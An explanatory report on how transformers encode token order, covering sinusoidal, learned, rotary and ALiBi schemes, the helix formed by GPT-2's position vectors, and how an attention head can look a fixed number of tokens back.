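# How small transformers represent token position and compute relative positions, and what embedding dimension has to do with it

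## What does a transformer have to work with when it needs the order of tokens?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually pieces of text, and turns each item into a vector that reflects the items around it. Most language models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA, are transformers. Their central operation, attention, compares items in pairs and ignores their positions. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so the model needs another source of information about order. Designers can add a vector representing position to each item, or build distance into the comparison itself. Most language models also restrict attention so that each item is compared only with itself and earlier items, which provides information about order even though the restriction wasn't introduced for that purpose.

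Researchers study how models use these sources mainly in small transformers, where they can often work out the computation from the weights. The smallest of these are toy models, which are trained on one artificial task and have between two and a few hundred coordinates per item. The largest is GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has 768 coordinates per item, 12 layers and about 124 million parameters.

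### The parts of the machine

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". A table assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers, called its embedding, where $d$ is the embedding dimension. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the rest of the procedure as pseudocode, but the outline below is enough for this report.

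Every layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector at each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. What a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. They compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth and expect them to be in high demand, since a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If a model stores position in the stream, position shares the stream's $d$ dimensions with the meaning of the word and everything the layers have computed so far.

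A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, and attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. For the attending token $i$, a head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. For each token $j$ that it might attend to, it computes a key, $W_K x_j$, and a value, $W_V x_j$. The dot product of query and key is the attention score. If we combine the two weight matrices into one, $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score is

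$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top M x_j$$

The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1. (Standard implementations first divide the scores by the square root of the head dimension, a constant that $M$ can absorb.) The head then averages the values with these weights, maps the result back to $d$ dimensions and adds it to the stream at token $i$. The query-key matrix $M$ is $d \times d$, but queries and keys have far fewer than $d$ coordinates (64 in GPT-2 small), so each head compares tokens using only low-dimensional projections of the stream.

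A language model must predict the next token without access to it. The causal mask ensures this by setting the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

The second part of the layer is the MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. In GPT-2, layer normalisation is applied before each part. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate.

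### Three tokens without positions

Suppose an attention head has no mask and no positional information, and $d = 2$. The token vectors are (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "bites" and (1, 1) for "man", and $M$ and the value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged. In "dog bites man", the token "bites" scores 0 with "dog", 1 with itself and 1 with "man". The softmax gives weights of about 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and the head's output at "bites" is (0.58, 0.84).

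If we swap the outer words, "bites" still scores 0 with "dog" and 1 with "man", so its weights are the same and its output is again (0.58, 0.84). The other two words also keep the same outputs in their new positions. More layers do not help, because an MLP applies the same function to each token and the next attention layer receives the same three vectors in a different order.

With the causal mask, "bites" attends only to itself and the word before it, so its output now depends on the order. The output is (0.27, 0.73) in "dog bites man" and (0.50, 1.00) in "man bites dog". Phuong and Hutter's claim that a transformer without positional embeddings would treat its input as a "bag of words" is true of unmasked models such as BERT but too strong for masked ones. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) draws that distinction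 and reports masked models that did well with no positional encoding. Still, one masked layer recovers little about order. If "bites" comes last, its output is the same whether "dog" or "man" comes first.

### Four ways to supply order

The simplest method is to train a vector $p_j$ for each position $j$ and add it to the embedding $e_j$ of the token there, so that the residual stream begins as $x_j = e_j + p_j$. GPT-2 does this with 1,024 position vectors, so it has no vector for a 1,025th token. The architecture doesn't fix how the vectors of neighbouring positions relate to one another, so the model learns this in training. In GPT-2 small, the learned vectors form a helix, as *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* shows.

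The original transformer of 2017 used a formula instead. Its sinusoidal vector for position $j$ consists of pairs of coordinates $\sin(\omega_m j)$ and $\cos(\omega_m j)$, with frequencies $\omega_m = 10000^{-2m/d}$ for $m = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1$. With $d = 8$, the four frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The fastest pair completes a cycle in about six tokens and the slowest in about 6,300. The formula gives a vector for any position, though a trained model may not be able to use it.

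Rotary encoding (RoPE), which LLaMA uses, rotates queries and keys instead of adding anything to the stream. It rotates two coordinates at a time, by angles proportional to the token's position, so position enters the score only through the offset $i - j$.

ALiBi also leaves the stream alone. It subtracts from the score a penalty that grows in proportion to distance:

$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j - c_h\,(i - j)$$

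The slope $c_h$ is fixed in advance and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. The steepest head subtracts 5 from the score of a token ten places back, which cuts its weight relative to the current token by a factor of about 150, while the flattest head subtracts only 0.04. The language model T5 uses a learned table instead of a straight line. Each short distance has its own entry, longer distances share entries, and all distances of 128 or more share the last one.

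RoPE and ALiBi provide the offset between tokens directly, while a model with added position vectors has to compute it from two absolute positions. If those vectors are added to the residual stream, a later head or MLP can also read them for other purposes. Elhage and colleagues instead added sinusoidal vectors only where their heads compute queries and keys, which gives the heads position while keeping it out of the stream.

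### The four terms of a score

When position vectors are part of the stream, the score that a first-layer head gives to a pair of tokens splits into four parts. Leaving layer normalisation aside for a moment:

$$s_{ij} = (e_i + p_i)^\top M (e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

*DeBERTa* (2020), which introduced a language model of that name, labels the parts content-to-content, content-to-position, position-to-content and position-to-position.

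The content-content term depends on the two tokens but not on their positions. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, computed it for GPT-2's first layer directly from the weights. When they ranked the entire vocabulary by this term with "iens" as the attending token, the top two tokens in head 7 were "sap" and "Al", the beginnings of "sapiens" and "Aliens". This preference is useful, but the term gives "sap" the same value whether it is one position back or 400.

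The content-position term lets a word attend more to certain positions, such as the start of the text, and the position-content term lets a position attend more to certain words. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (2025) interprets both through grammatical roles: a word fits with whatever usually fills a certain slot, or a slot fits with a certain word. This interpretation makes most sense for short sentences in which the subject reliably comes early, since position 500 of a long document has hardly any typical content.

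The content-position term depends on $j$'s position but not $i$'s, and the position-content term depends on $i$'s but not $j$'s, so neither can express "one place back". Only $p_i^\top M p_j$ depends on both positions. It amounts to a table with one number for every pair of positions, regardless of which tokens are there. A head that uses position vectors to find a token at a fixed offset has to get the offset from this table.

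Sinusoidal vectors show how an offset can come out of two absolute positions. If $M$ leaves vectors unchanged, each pair of coordinates contributes $\sin(\omega_m i)\sin(\omega_m j) + \cos(\omega_m i)\cos(\omega_m j)$, which equals $\cos(\omega_m(i-j))$. As *Momentum Attention* (2026) sets out, the whole term is then

$$p_i^\top p_j = \sum_m \cos(\omega_m (i - j))$$

and the absolute places have dropped out. The sum is largest at offset 0, however. With $d = 8$ it is 4 for the token itself and about 3.54 for its neighbour, so this head prefers the current token to the previous one, and by a modest margin. Looking one place back takes an $M$ that does some work.

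Designers have disagreed about whether the mixed terms are useful. *DeBERTa* argues that both should be kept because the attention between two words depends on their contents together with their relative position. However, its mixed terms use vectors for relative distance, so they can express things that the absolute terms above cannot. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020) drops the mixed terms. Its model, TUPE, computes word scores and position scores with separate matrices, and it outperformed its baselines on the GLUE language-understanding benchmark with 30% of their pre-training computation. TUPE also changed how a special summary token handles position, so the gain can't be attributed to removing the mixed terms alone.

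Kamoda and colleagues offer more direct evidence from GPT-2, which has all four terms. Its queries also include a constant offset, called a bias, which adds two more terms, one that depends on the attended token's content and one that depends on its position. Layer normalisation divides each term by the standard deviation of the vectors involved. Kamoda and colleagues removed one term at a time from the scores, recomputed the softmax and measured how much the attention weights changed. In the heads they show, the two mixed terms mattered less than the other four. The two purely positional terms together favoured nearby tokens.

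How much this shows in the final attention pattern varies by head. On ordinary web text, head 7 attended to its nearest neighbours, much as expected from the positional terms. Head 1 mostly attended to the current token, contrary to what the positional terms would suggest, because its content-content values range from about −47 to 127 and outweigh a positional term that stays between about −40 and 0. *Positional kernels of attention heads* describes a similar spread in the same layer: head 7 is local, head 9's positional effect weakens slowly with distance, and head 5 is close to uniform.

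The expansion is exact only in the first layer, because in later layers the stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, some of which carry their own positional information.

### Copying the previous token

The simplest task that requires an offset is fetching the previous token at every position in the text. An attention head that does this is called a previous-token head. A much more useful ability depends on this one.

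Elhage and colleagues found the connection in transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. Most of these models were small only in depth, since they were as wide as GPT-2 small, with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. The two-layer models developed induction heads, which continue repeated text. Suppose a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and, later, "Mrs" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies "Mrs" into the residual stream at "Dursley". In the second layer, an induction head forms a query from the later "Mrs" that matches this copy, so it attends to "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

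A single layer cannot do it this way, because its key at "Dursley" contains nothing about the previous word. To check that the heads were not relying on familiar phrases, the researchers fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still found the right places. A later correction to one of the paper's diagrams kept the link to the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Models that keep position vectors in the residual stream have a second possible route, in which heads use those vectors as addresses and calculate with them.

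For a head to do the previous-token task using position vectors alone, $p_i^\top M p_j$ must be larger at $j = i - 1$ than at any other position the mask allows, for every position $i$ after the first. The gap must be large enough that the softmax puts most of the weight on position $i - 1$.

*Sparse attention 4*, a write-up of a toy model trained on this task, describes a solution with two-dimensional position vectors. The model could not learn the task without position vectors. With them, training pushed the vector of the previous place in the opposite direction to the vectors of the current place and the two earlier ones, roughly along the line (1, 1). The learned $M$ is negative along that line, so it lowers the scores of places on the same side as the current token and raises the score of the previous place. This works because the toy model can reserve a direction for the previous place.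 In running text, however, every place is the previous one for its successor, so a single matrix $M$ has to pick out $p_{i-1}$ given $p_i$ for every $i$.

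## What shape do learned position vectors take?

A single matrix $M$ can do this for every position if the same rotation leads from each position's vector to the next, because $M$ can then reverse that rotation. If the vectors point in unrelated directions, the head has to treat each pair of neighbours as a separate case. The vectors are unrelated at the start of training because they are initialized randomly.

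### The helix in GPT-2

Adam Yedidia's 2023 post *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the 1,024 learned position vectors of GPT-2 small. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions account for about 90% of the vectors' variance, although each vector has 768 coordinates. In a plot of those three directions, the positions run in order along a helix, like the thread of a screw.

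Yedidia made the same plot for nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford. Eight show a clear helix. GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's largest, has only a hint of one, and neither Yedidia nor the commenters could explain why. The Stanford helices are shakier and have more loops, and three dimensions capture less of their variance. Stanford and OpenAI trained their models on different text, and Yedidia knew of no other difference that might explain this.

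Two positions don't fit the curve. Position 0, which usually holds a special marker that opens the text, is always an outlier. Position 1,023, the last one, is an outlier too. No later token can attend to it, so its vector may get almost no training signal if the training code only scores predictions inside the 1,024-token window. In OpenAI's models, the vectors for the first hundred or so positions are also further apart than later ones and lie partly in other directions, so the start of the helix looks frayed. When Yedidia left these positions out, the fraying disappeared and three dimensions captured substantially more of the variance.

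The helix doesn't require a deep network. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports one in a model with two layers and no MLPs, again with positions 0 and 1,023 as exceptions. The post also shows that the dot product of two position vectors falls as the distance between their positions grows, then begins to oscillate. The vectors' lengths shrink over the first positions, then stay roughly constant.

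Yedidia also plotted GPT-2 small's token embeddings along the three main position directions and found that they lie mostly outside those directions. The model adds the token and position vectors, but if a word contributes almost nothing to the position subspace, a head can read the position without interference from the word, nearly as well as if the two were stored in separate coordinates. The position subspace takes up only three of the 768 available dimensions, or 0.4%.

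### Position in the later layers

The position vectors only describe the stream at the input. To follow position through the network, Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, ran thousands of texts through several models and split each residual vector into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

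Here $h_{c,t}$ is the vector at position $t$ of text $c$, and $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions of text $c$, minus $\mu$, and it mostly reflects the text's topic. The remainder includes most of what is specific to the individual token.

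Song and Zhong then estimated the rank of the position part, which is the number of directions that stand out from noise. They also measured the size of the strongest positional direction relative to the strongest direction of variation in the whole stream. A relative size of 1 means that nothing in the stream varies more than position does.

| Model | Source of position | Embedding dimension | Estimated rank of position part | Relative size |
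|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | learned vectors | 384 | 7.9 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 small | learned vectors | 768 | 11.4 | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 768 | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM, 560 million parameters | ALiBi | 1,024 | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | RoPE | 4,096 | 9.4 | 0.14 |

The rank, averaged over layers, stays between about 8 and 13 while the embedding dimension varies more than tenfold, so wider models don't seem to use more directions for position. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in training and position scheme, and the smallest was given texts of only 128 tokens, compared with 512 for the others.

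The estimated rank at GPT-2's input is 15, which is compatible with Yedidia's three dimensions because three directions hold most of the variance, and about a dozen more are weak but still distinguishable from noise. The weak directions may matter a good deal, because neighbouring positions have almost the same coordinates along a curve that changes slowly, so finer distinctions have to come from directions that change faster.

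GPT-2's layers change the input helix. After the first layer, the residual vectors already point in almost entirely different directions than at the input, and by the last layer they are about 110 times as long. Their position part still traces a smooth curve. On ordinary web text, the relative size of this part stays above 0.97 through layer 8 and falls to 0.075 after the last layer, where the residual stream feeds directly into the prediction.

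A position part also appears in BLOOM and Llama 2, which add no position vectors to the residual stream. It is tiny at the input and grows to a relative size of about 0.14 after one layer, so the layers must produce it. In Llama 2, nearly all of its magnitude then lies along a single direction, so it only loosely resembles GPT-2's helix.

Song and Zhong found that position is separated from content, as Yedidia saw at the input. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the position parts and context parts averages about 0.05, compared with about 0.1 expected for random directions.

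### Why waves appear

Such curves can arise when the inner product of two position vectors depends only on the offset between them, so that $p_i^\top p_j = g(i-j)$. The matrix $G$ of these products is then constant along each diagonal. PCA obtains its coordinates from the eigenvectors of $G$ (after centring), which are the patterns across positions that the matrix multiplies by a constant.

Take four positions arranged in a ring, so that the last is next to the first. Let the inner product be 2 for a position with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 for opposite positions:

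$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&1\\ 1&2&1&0\\ 0&1&2&1\\ 1&0&1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

$G$ doubles the patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which are a cosine and a sine wave sampled at four points. It multiplies the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) by 4 and (1, −1, 1, −1) by 0. Each position's coordinate along a direction is its entry in that direction's pattern, scaled so that the pattern's squared entries sum to its eigenvalue. This gives the position vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), whose inner products match $G$. The first coordinate is the same for every position, and the other two go around a circle.

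The same thing happens in a ring of any size. For a wave of frequency $\omega$, the neighbours $m$ places ahead and $m$ places behind always combine into a multiple of the wave's value at the centre:

$$\cos(\omega(j+m)) + \cos(\omega(j-m)) = 2\cos(\omega m)\cos(\omega j)$$

Since $G$ gives both neighbours the same weight, it can only rescale the wave. It rescales the sine of the same frequency by the same factor, so the waves come in pairs with equal factors, and plotting one wave of a pair against the other gives a circle.

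Text is a line, however, and positions near either end lack neighbours on one side. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, solved a version of this problem while studying words. They observed that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them, and that the same is true of historical years. Months form a ring and years a line. For a line that runs from −1 to 1, with similarity falling off as $\exp(-|\Delta x|/\sigma)$, the coordinates are still waves, with amplitudes

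$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

but their frequencies $k_n$ no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the line. With $\sigma = 1$, the first three waves complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so a plot of the first few components shows a smooth open loop, and the faster waves add ripples to it. Karkada and colleagues found these curves both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

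The fast waves carry the finer detail, so a few dimensions are enough to locate a word roughly, but locating it precisely takes more. Karkada and colleagues prove that, in the periodic case, a linear readout of a word's place from the first $r$ components can have a squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/r$.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result beyond lines and rings. It reports that any symmetry group that leaves the co-occurrence statistics of a family of words unchanged determines the building blocks of their embeddings. Rotations of a ring give sine waves, and rotations of a sphere give the spherical arrangement that researchers have found for stars and other celestial objects.

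Both papers prove their results for word embeddings that reflect co-occurrence counts. Position vectors are trained through attention, so the proofs don't apply to them directly, but the algebra of $G$ still does if their inner products depend mainly on offset. This is plausible because, as one commenter on Yedidia's post suggested, many patterns in text depend on how tokens are arranged relative to one another rather than on their place in the document. After the early positions, the two-layer model's dot products do appear to depend mainly on offset.

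The symmetry is only approximate. Early vectors are longer than later ones, and the first and last positions have no counterpart elsewhere. The models' behaviour also depends on absolute position. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) reports that models with learned position vectors break down when the same text is shifted to other positions.

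### Why the curve isn't a straight line

A straight line would also treat all positions alike, since each step along it is the same. Commenters on *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* proposed that the model can't use one because some vectors would be too long. If neighbours are one unit apart, a line of 1,024 positions is 1,023 units long, so some vectors must be more than 500 units long. A coiled curve can have the same length and stay close to the origin.

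Layer normalisation would in any case remove the information carried by a vector's length. If position $j$ were stored as $j$ times a fixed vector $v$, normalisation would turn positions 10 and 500 into the same vector. Adding a token embedding helps distinguish neighbouring positions only near the start of the sequence. If the embedding is perpendicular to $v$ and equally long, moving from position 1 to position 2 turns the sum by about 18 degrees, but moving from 100 to 101 turns it by less than 0.01 degrees.

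A circle avoids this problem, but the positions on it either sit very close together or overlap after a full turn. Stretching the circle along a third direction separates the turns and gives a helix.

This account is often set against the symmetry argument, but the two fit together. If inner products depend only on offset, then every vector's inner product with itself is the same, so all the vectors have equal length. The symmetry argument therefore assumes from the outset what the commenters want to explain. An ideal helix doesn't strictly satisfy it either:

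$$p_j = (a\cos\omega j,\; a\sin\omega j,\; bj)$$

These vectors get longer as $j$ grows. The distance between two of them depends only on their offset, but that is also true of points on a straight line. Requiring equal steps therefore permits both shapes, while limiting the vectors' length rules out the line. Over a finite stretch of text, the third coordinate could be part of a very slow wave, which would keep the lengths nearly equal. Nobody in the discussion tested this. Training the same small model with and without layer normalisation would test it directly.

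### Would PCA show waves anyway?

PCA tends to turn smooth curves into waves, whatever produced them. The clearest case is a random walk, in which each of 1,024 vectors equals the previous one plus an independent random step, so nothing about the sequence is periodic. For a long walk in many dimensions, the first principal component is half a cycle of a cosine, the second is a full cycle and the third is one and a half. Component $n$ holds a share $6/(\pi^2 n^2)$ of the variance, which comes to about 61%, 15% and 7%. The first three components together hold 83%, not far below the 90% in GPT-2 small.

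A theorem of Song and Zhong raises the same worry. If the inner-product matrix is smooth, a few low-frequency waves must reproduce it closely. The error is at most $6/(8k)^m$ times a measure of roughness, where $k$ is the number of waves and $m$ is the order of smoothness. With ten waves and $m = 2$, the factor is about 0.001. In GPT-2 the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.7% of the sum of the matrix's squared Fourier coefficients, but this largely follows from the matrix's smoothness.

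The smoothness is still a finding, because random initial vectors don't have it and some trained models don't acquire it. Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer to add numbers of five to ten digits. It reached over 99% accuracy, yet its inner-product matrix was full of breaks, and the ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of it. The model also got most sums with shorter numbers wrong. Song and Zhong suspect that the lack of smoothness caused these errors, but the model had never seen such short numbers in training, which could explain them equally well.

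Some features of the helix are also harder to explain with a random walk. A helix needs two components that share a frequency and are a quarter of a cycle apart, but every component of a random walk has its own frequency. The dot products in the two-layer model also suggest that the helix is more than an effect of applying PCA to a random walk. They oscillate with distance, and PCA can't have created the oscillation because the dot products use every coordinate of the vectors.

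A stronger test would predict the curve before plotting it. Karkada and colleagues do this for words by measuring how co-occurrence falls off with time and deriving the amplitudes and frequencies that the embeddings should have. They also deleted every co-occurrence between two months from their Wikipedia statistics. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. This work includes no comparable prediction for GPT-2's position vectors.

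Even a correct prediction wouldn't show that a model uses the curve. Lu and Guo (2023), in *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, report helices in both the encoder and the decoder of a transformer, but that model received sinusoidal vectors, whose slow pairs already trace circles. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the positional information, for example by blurring or swapping the position vectors, and see how the model's attention or answers change.

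### Swapping positions in a small model

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) carried out such a swap in *Circuit explained*. Their transformer has a two-layer encoder that reads a puzzle, a two-layer decoder that writes the answer, and 128 coordinates per token. In the puzzles, some symbols stand for colours and others for functions that rearrange those colours. If B means blue and D means pink, the example "B S D = pink blue pink" shows that S outputs its second argument, its first, and its second again. If A means red, the correct answer to "A S B" is therefore "blue red blue". The model solved 94% of new puzzles.

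Tang and colleagues traced how it does this. Some heads label each colour in the example with the position of its symbol, so "pink" carries the information "third". Other heads label each colour available for the answer with the position of its symbol in the question, so "blue" is now labelled "third" because B is the third symbol there. The decoder then finds the colour whose position matches. The rule works for new combinations because none of these steps depends on which colour a symbol means.

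To test this account, the researchers swapped the positional information of the two arguments at an early head and left the decoder's queries unchanged. As predicted, the head that picks the next colour switched its attention to the other colour, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Randomly shuffling the positions did not produce this systematic switch. The drop was partial, apparently because other heads do some of the same work.

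The experiment shows that a small transformer can keep position separate from content and use position in calculations. It doesn't show what shape learned position vectors would take, because the vectors were fixed sinusoids. The mechanism is also rigid. When the researchers moved the function symbol from the middle of the expression to the front, the model's performance fell to chance.

### When training recovers the true positions

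How well a model learns its position vectors depends on their initial values. Ito, Cocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning positional encodings in transformers depends on initialization*, tested this with a simplified form of Sudoku on a four-by-four grid. The model receives the grid as a sequence of 16 tokens and has to work out which symbol belongs in the marked square. The token order is misleading because the true positions are two-dimensional. For example, the first squares of two neighbouring rows touch in the grid but are four places apart in the sequence.

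The versions differed only in the spread $\sigma$ of the random numbers that their position vectors started from, which was between 0.1 and 2.0. Every version learned the training puzzles. On new puzzles, average accuracy was 96% with $\sigma = 0.2$, 89% with $\sigma = 1$ and 38% with $\sigma = 2$. A model with sinusoidal vectors for the true rows and columns reached 98%, which wasn't a statistically reliable improvement over the best version with learned vectors. Ordinary one-dimensional sinusoids reached 78% and rotary encoding 81%.

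The learned vectors explain the difference. Ito and colleagues rotated each set to match the two-dimensional sinusoids as closely as possible, then measured the remaining distance. The smaller it was, the better the model did on new puzzles, with a correlation of −0.98 across the versions. Large random vectors already distinguish every square, so a model can memorise the training puzzles without moving them much. With small ones, training has to build the distinctions, and the structure of the task shapes them. Starting smaller isn't always better, however, as accuracy dipped slightly at $\sigma = 0.1$. The researchers traced this dip to the Adam optimiser.

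They found similar effects in a simulated network of 15 nodes and in brain scans divided into 360 regions. In the simulation, vectors initialized with small values recovered the nodes' three clusters. In the brain data, these vectors came closest to matching the known functional networks. Members of those networks can lie far apart, so the vectors captured which regions work together, not just where they are.

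All these models read their input in both directions, without a causal mask, and none predicted text. Ito and colleagues note that standard encodings may be the better choice for next-token prediction, where the tokens are already in the right order.

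## How can one attention head look a fixed number of tokens back?

A head looks $k$ tokens back if its score is highest at $j = i-k$ for every attending position $i$. As with the previous token, one fixed matrix $M$ can produce these scores if the same rotation takes each position vector to the next. In the simplest case, the position vectors lie on a circle.

### Turning the circle

Take two-dimensional position vectors, each an angle $\omega$ further round the circle than the last, and let $M$ be the matrix that rotates a vector by $k\omega$:

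$$p_i = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega i\\ \sin\omega i\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}\cos k\omega & -\sin k\omega\\ \sin k\omega & \cos k\omega\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $p_j$ by $M$ moves it $k$ places forward, to $p_{j+k}$. The score is the dot product of two vectors of length 1, which equals the cosine of the angle between them:

$$p_i^\top M p_j = p_i^\top p_{j+k} = \cos(\omega(i-j-k))$$

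The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at $j = i-k$, whatever $i$ is.

With eight positions on the circle, numbered 0 to 7, $\omega$ is 45 degrees. Suppose the head has no mask and looks one place back from position 5:

| Attended position | 4 | 3 and 5 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Weight at β = 1 | 27% | 20% each | 10% each | 5% each | 4% |
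| Weight at β = 10 | 90% | 5% each | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The right position gets the most weight in both rows, but at β = 1 it gets slightly more than its neighbours because the score gap is only 0.29. Larger query and key weights raise β. The gap equals $1-\cos\omega$, so it is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of positions on the circle.

The causal mask doesn't block the head from attending to its target, since the target always comes before the attending token. Only position 0 has no earlier token, so it attends to itself.

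### Adding frequencies

If the text is longer than eight tokens, the position vectors repeat. Position 12 has the same vector as position 4, so a head looking one token back from position 13 splits its weight equally between them. A slower rotation delays the repeat but puts neighboring positions closer together on the circle.

Several circles with different frequencies avoid this trade-off. Each takes two coordinates, and $M$ rotates each by $k$ times its own frequency, so the scores add up:

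$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \cos(\omega_m(i-j-k))$$

Every circle's cosine equals 1 at the target, but at most other positions the cosines differ, so their sum is lower. Suppose we add a second circle that completes a turn every five positions, or 72 degrees per step. The target now scores 2. A position one place off scores 0.71 + 0.31 = 1.02, so its gap from the target grows from 0.29 to 0.98. A position eight places off, which used to tie with the target, scores 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Part of the wider gap comes from the vectors being longer, but if we shorten them to length 1, the gap one place off is still 0.49.

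The two circles line up exactly only every 40 positions, but they nearly line up sooner. Fifteen positions off, the second circle has completed three turns and the first is one step short of completing two, so the score is 1.71 and the gap is back to 0.29. Longer texts need more frequencies or a larger β.

Fast circles contribute much more than slow ones to finding an exact position. A 64-dimensional head has room for 32 frequencies. In the standard sinusoidal formula, these run from 1 radian per token down to about 0.0001. With all 32 weighted equally, the target scores 32 and its neighbour about 30.9. The four fastest frequencies account for 90% of that difference, and the slowest 20 or so contribute almost nothing. A head that has to find the previous token could therefore do without most of its slow frequencies.

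### A parabola works, a straight line doesn't

A head can also do the job without any rotation, by scoring each position by minus its squared distance from the target:

$$-(i-k-j)^2 = -(i-k)^2 + 2(i-k)j - j^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every attended position $j$. Adding a constant to all the scores multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by the total. The head only needs the other two terms, and they form a dot product of two-dimensional vectors:

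$$2(i-k)j - j^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2(i-k)\\ -1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{pmatrix}j\\ j^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The keys $(j, j^2)$ lie on a parabola. To look one place back from position 6, the head uses the query (10, −1), which gives positions 4, 5 and 6 the scores 24, 25 and 24. The target's score is 1 higher than its neighbors' scores wherever the target is in the sequence. A parabola never returns to an earlier point, so there are no false matches. If the scores are multiplied by β = 5 before the softmax, the target gets about 99% of the weight.

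The drawback is that the keys get large, with a second coordinate of a million at position 1,000. Scaling positions to lie between 0 and 1 keeps the keys small but divides the gap by the square of the text's length, so long texts are a problem for the parabola, as they are for the circle. The two constructions are closely related because a cosine is almost a parabola near its peak: $\cos x \approx 1 - x^2/2$.

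The squared term is essential because a score that is linear in $j$ rises or falls steadily across the text. Its maximum is therefore at the earliest or latest position the mask allows, even if the slope depends on $i$. ALiBi's distance penalty is an example of a linear score. With a slope of 1/2, the previous token gets 61% as much weight as the current one if their contents score equally, and a steeper slope lowers that percentage. A linear score could pick out the previous token if the mask also hid the current one, but the usual causal mask doesn't.

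### What rotary encoding builds in

RoPE moves the rotation from the position vectors into the head's queries and keys. If $R$ stands for one step of rotation in all coordinate pairs at once, each pair at its own frequency, the score is

$$(R^i W_Q x_i)^\top (R^j W_K x_j) = (W_Q x_i)^\top R^{\,j-i}\, W_K x_j$$

because transposing a rotation reverses it. Written out pair by pair, this is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m A_m \cos(\omega_m(i-j) - \varphi_m)$$

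where $A_m$ is the length of the query times the length of the key in pair $m$, and $\varphi_m$ is the angle from the query to the key before RoPE rotates them. If $\varphi_m = k\omega_m$ in every pair, all the cosines peak at offset $k$. The weight matrices can supply these fixed angles. The lengths $A_m$ control the sharpness and also how much each frequency counts.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) uses this construction to prove that for any query and any distance, some key gets its largest weight at exactly that distance. It also proves that a RoPE head can put as close to 100% of its weight as desired on the previous token, in texts up to a fixed length, if its queries and keys are large enough in magnitude. The proof needs only one frequency. At 1 radian per token, no whole number of steps completes an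 exact number of turns, so no other offset ties with the target. But 44 steps are almost exactly seven turns, so a token 44 places from the target scores 99.98% of the maximum. In practice, a head needs several frequencies to tell such positions apart.

The result contradicts the common explanation that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. Scores tend to fade if the query and key are aligned before the rotation, but if they start out misaligned, the score can rise with distance, and a previous-token head depends on this. For random queries and keys, Barbero and colleagues show that the expected score is zero at every distance.

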